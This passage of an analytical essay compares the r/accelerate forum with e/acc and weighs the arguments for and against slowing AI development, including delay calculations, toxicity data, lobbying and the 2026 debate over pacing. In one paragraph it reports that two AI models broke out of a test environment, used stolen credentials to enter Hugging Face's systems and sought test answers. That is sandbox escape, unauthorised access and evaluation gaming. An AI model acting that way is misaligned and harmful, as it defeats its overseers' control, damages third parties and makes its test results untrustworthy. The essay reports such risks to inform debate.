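The difference in form is the best documented of the three. E/acc spread through Twitter, including its live audio rooms, and through manifestos on the newsletter platform Substack. It was small at first, and the tweets Know Your Meme cites as examples of its early popularity had around 200 likes each. The investors who later added "e/acc" to their profiles brought it to a much larger audience. Several of its best-known supporters, including Verdon and Andreessen, have money in AI. R/accelerate has no comparable public figure. 404 Media and Latin Times quote its moderators without naming them, and its members' jobs and investments are unknown, so we can't say that they have less of a financial interest in AI than e/acc's supporters.

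An important difference is that r/accelerate can exclude people. Its moderators decide who may post, as the bans of 2025 showed, whereas anyone can put "e/acc" in a profile on X, and the founders can't remove it from someone whose views they dislike. Pseudonyms are a less important difference, since Verdon also wrote under one.

A ban on decels would be in tension with e/acc's doctrine. The founders oppose central control because it reduces variety, and removing one side of an argument also reduces variety within a forum. A defender could reply that the variety that matters is among forums, because Reddit has thousands of them competing for users and anyone can start another. That reply is reasonable, and r/accelerate itself began as an alternative to other forums.

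## What the community shows about opposition to AI safety

If r/accelerate's moderators ban people who argue for slowing down, members will hear that argument mainly from its opponents. The argument begins with a technical problem. Companies train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and they can't reliably predict how a system will act in situations unlike its tests. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Google DeepMind researcher: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." When a weak system misbehaves, its developers can switch it off and correct it. A system much more capable than people might prevent that, and if it killed everyone or took control for good, nobody could learn from the mistake.

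An incident in July 2026 made the worry more concrete. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were after the answers to a test that OpenAI was giving them, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, which an accelerationist could fairly count as evidence that defenders can cope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the damage was minimal but argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

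Estimates of the danger vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's figure of 20% for a catastrophic outcome and Amodei's of 10–25%. These are judgements, and nobody can measure the true figure. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is far more pessimistic, thinks the disagreement is itself a reason to stop. He says that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

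Safety advocates also think competition prevents any one company from stopping, because its rivals would carry on. Many of them therefore want an agreement that binds everyone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

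### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen's reply, that slowing AI costs lives, comes without numbers, but it is easy to supply some for illustration. Suppose that 60 million people die each year and that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, so the delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than

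$$\frac{0.1 \times 60\ \text{million}}{8.2\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.0007,$$

or about 0.07 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would need the year to bring it down to 9.93%. If AI would prevent every death, the year would have to bring it down to about 9.27%.

On these numbers, even a small reduction in risk would justify a delay, but the calculation assumes that a delay can reduce the risk. If careful companies stopped for a year and careless ones didn't, the risk could stay the same, or rise as the careless ones caught up.

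The benefits are uncertain too. New medicines have to go through trials and reach patients, so a year's delay in AI research might delay cures by less than a year, and doctors could keep using existing models. I've also left out people not yet born. Anyone who counts future generations will accept a long delay for a cut in risk far smaller than 0.07 points.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to existential risk, worked through the question for people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since 170,000 people die every day without it. His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it cures ageing. Launching it raises life expectancy if the chance $x$ that it kills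 everyone satisfies

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which means any risk below about 97%.

That figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is not an argument against waiting five years. When Bostrom lets the date vary and assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, the best delay is often a few years. It is shorter if safety research moves very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting gains little. He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This is much more cautious than "accelerate or die", and it requires someone who is able to stop at the right moment.

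Bostrom's timing models overstate how many people would die during a delay of a year or two because they give everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match 40 years of remaining life. Among 8.2 billion people, that would be 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his daily figure. Actual deaths are lower because they are concentrated among the old. In his results, lower mortality lengthens the best pause, though not dramatically.

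In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to counting only people now alive. He points out that many of them care about future generations, so the calculation leaves out some of their own preferences. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. The point about preferences seems right to me. The consent requirement is harder to apply, because a delay also imposes deaths on people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom warns in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has not covered other important factors, so nobody should read the 97% as a policy recommendation.

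Two other papers from late 2026 examine how much time a slowdown gains and how much safety that time is worth. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), cutting research delays the arrival of advanced AI by less than one might expect, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. If returns to research capacity are proportional, the formula is

$$e^{\gamma T} = 1 + \frac{x_0}{x}\left(e^{\gamma T_0} - 1\right),$$

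where $T_0$ is the time to arrival at full speed, $T$ the time after a cut, $x_0/x$ the factor by which research shrinks, and $\gamma$ the growth rate of capacity. With $T_0$ at two years and $\gamma$ at 0.5 a year (my numbers), halving research moves arrival to about three years from now, not four.

The same paper measures the value of delay as the fall in risk per extra month. By that measure, the illustrative break-even above is a fall of about 0.006 percentage points a month, or 0.06 if AI would prevent every death. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that the models a lab has already built remain dangerous while it waits, which advocates of a pause can easily forget. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk those models pose during that month.

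Much of the argument therefore depends on predictions, and there is some evidence that the people arguing see it that way. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% reached incompatible conclusions, mainly because of different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Reddit users may reason differently from podcast guests, and someone who would welcome machine successors also disagrees about values. Still, an enthusiast who wants AI to cure diseases and an advocate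 of a pause may want the same future.

### Hostility on Reddit and opinion outside it

On Reddit, the two sides often attack each other instead. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues removed empty, deleted and very short posts from their collection and had a language model label the remaining 335,647. The model labeled a post toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would likely drive someone out of a discussion.

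| Type of forum | Toxic posts |
|---|---:|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% |
| Mixed | 24.7% |
| General AI | 4.4% |

The gap between forums devoted to the conflict and general forums is large and statistically significant. The differences among pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed forums are not significant when each forum counts as one observation ($p = 0.70$), so the study is not good evidence that AI's supporters are ruder than its opponents.

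In pro-AI forums, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. In anti-AI forums, 46.5% of toxic posts attacked people who support it, and many of the rest targeted AI systems and companies. Toxic posts in general forums mostly targeted the technology and its makers. These figures don't show whether one-sided forums encourage contempt for the other side or attract people who already feel it.

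Nearly all the pro-AI posts came from r/DefendingAIArt, so it would be a mistake to apply these figures to r/accelerate. Banning opponents might make a forum more polite by leaving members nobody to argue with, or ruder by removing the people who would object to rudeness. The study also excluded comments, where much of the arguing on Reddit takes place.

A forum like r/accelerate also can't be used to measure public opinion. People join because the subject already interests them, the most interested members post the most, and moderators then remove some of those who disagree. Suppose 700 enthusiasts and 300 doubters join, and moderators ban 240 of the doubters. The forum goes from 70% enthusiastic to 92% without anyone changing their mind. Having many members doesn't make the forum representative either. The United States has about 260 million adults, so if only one in a hundred wanted AI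 developed as fast as possible, that would still be 2.6 million people, enough to fill a very busy subreddit. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people would be a far better measure of the country's views.

Surveys suggest that enthusiasm about AI is a minority position. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use. Those adults don't necessarily want to slow AI down, since a person can worry about jobs or fake videos and still want better models. The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about its proposed prohibition in its own polling, and 64% agreed with it, while 5% supported the status quo. I put less weight on the exact numbers because an advocacy group chose the question, but they still make it hard to believe that most people quietly agree with r/accelerate.

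### Enthusiasts and lobbyists

Opposition to AI regulation also has wealthy backers, whose campaigns are easy to confuse with the enthusiasm of ordinary users. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its funders include Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who favour light AI regulation and opposes some who want stricter rules.

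Posting on r/accelerate is free, but it affects a law only if a politician notices the post or the user also votes, donates or writes to a representative. A super PAC, by contrast, can buy advertisements in a close race whether or not many voters share its views. Forum users can remain anonymous, while a super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, although money can pass through other organisations first.

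No published evidence shows that any lobby pays r/accelerate's moderators or members, or that the forum has affected a bill. Unpaid enthusiasts can still be useful to lobbyists, who like to point to popular support. Showing that the forum was part of a campaign would require evidence of payment or coordination, not just similar slogans.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

During 2026, the people building AI increasingly asked for a way to slow it down. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, who endorsed it, counted 1,224 signatories, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August.

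Mowshowitz also relays a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. This doesn't show that the other employees disagreed, and the signatories included chief scientists and company founders.

Some signers of the letter were friendly to acceleration. Roon, who had warned Verdon that one AI might dominate the rest, signed under that pseudonym. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, addressed "my accelerationist followers", promising to stand with them against death and disease and to fight any permanent pause. Soares, by contrast, thought the letter played down the danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading proponent of acceleration,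 said "we may have to pace" development so that society could prepare.

In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also pressed the labs to work together on pacing.

Amodei's essay appeared later that month and went further than the July letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he wrote. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first proposal.

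Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that was winning. Saunders's *AIPolitics 29* (2026) recounts that the Trump adviser David Sacks told the labs to go ahead and stop pretending they needed permission. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said safety was the companies' responsibility.

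Sacks had a point, since no law stops Anthropic from slowing its own research. But if one company slows down alone, a less careful rival may just take the lead, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. These are reasons to involve the government, though they are also convenient for a company that doesn't want to fall behind.

In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Anthropic already had a 14-day version in place internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company.

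Nobody has documented how r/accelerate's members reacted to any of this. A ban on people who want AI slowed down would, if read literally, cover Amodei, although he expects AI to cure most major diseases within ten years and runs one of the companies developing it fastest.

Accelerationists and safety advocates did find a common opponent that month. On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic was due to go public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that benefit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Verdon signed it, as did Soares, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI.

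Their reasons were very different. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Verdon was worried about Anthropic accumulating power and using regulation to restrict its competitors. The statement's wording fits his concern, since it warns that self-improving AI could "concentrate power and escape human control", and a signatory may care about only one of those dangers. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, PauseAI would still want its rivals to stop, while Verdon would want them to keep going. Dellinger calls the signatories' reasons "usually self-serving", which seems unfair to Verdon on this point, since he has long argued against concentrated control of AI.

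About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). The list may understate agreement among safety groups. Hendrycks said many had told him privately that they agreed but feared losing funding or their relationship with Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this without knowing which groups he meant.
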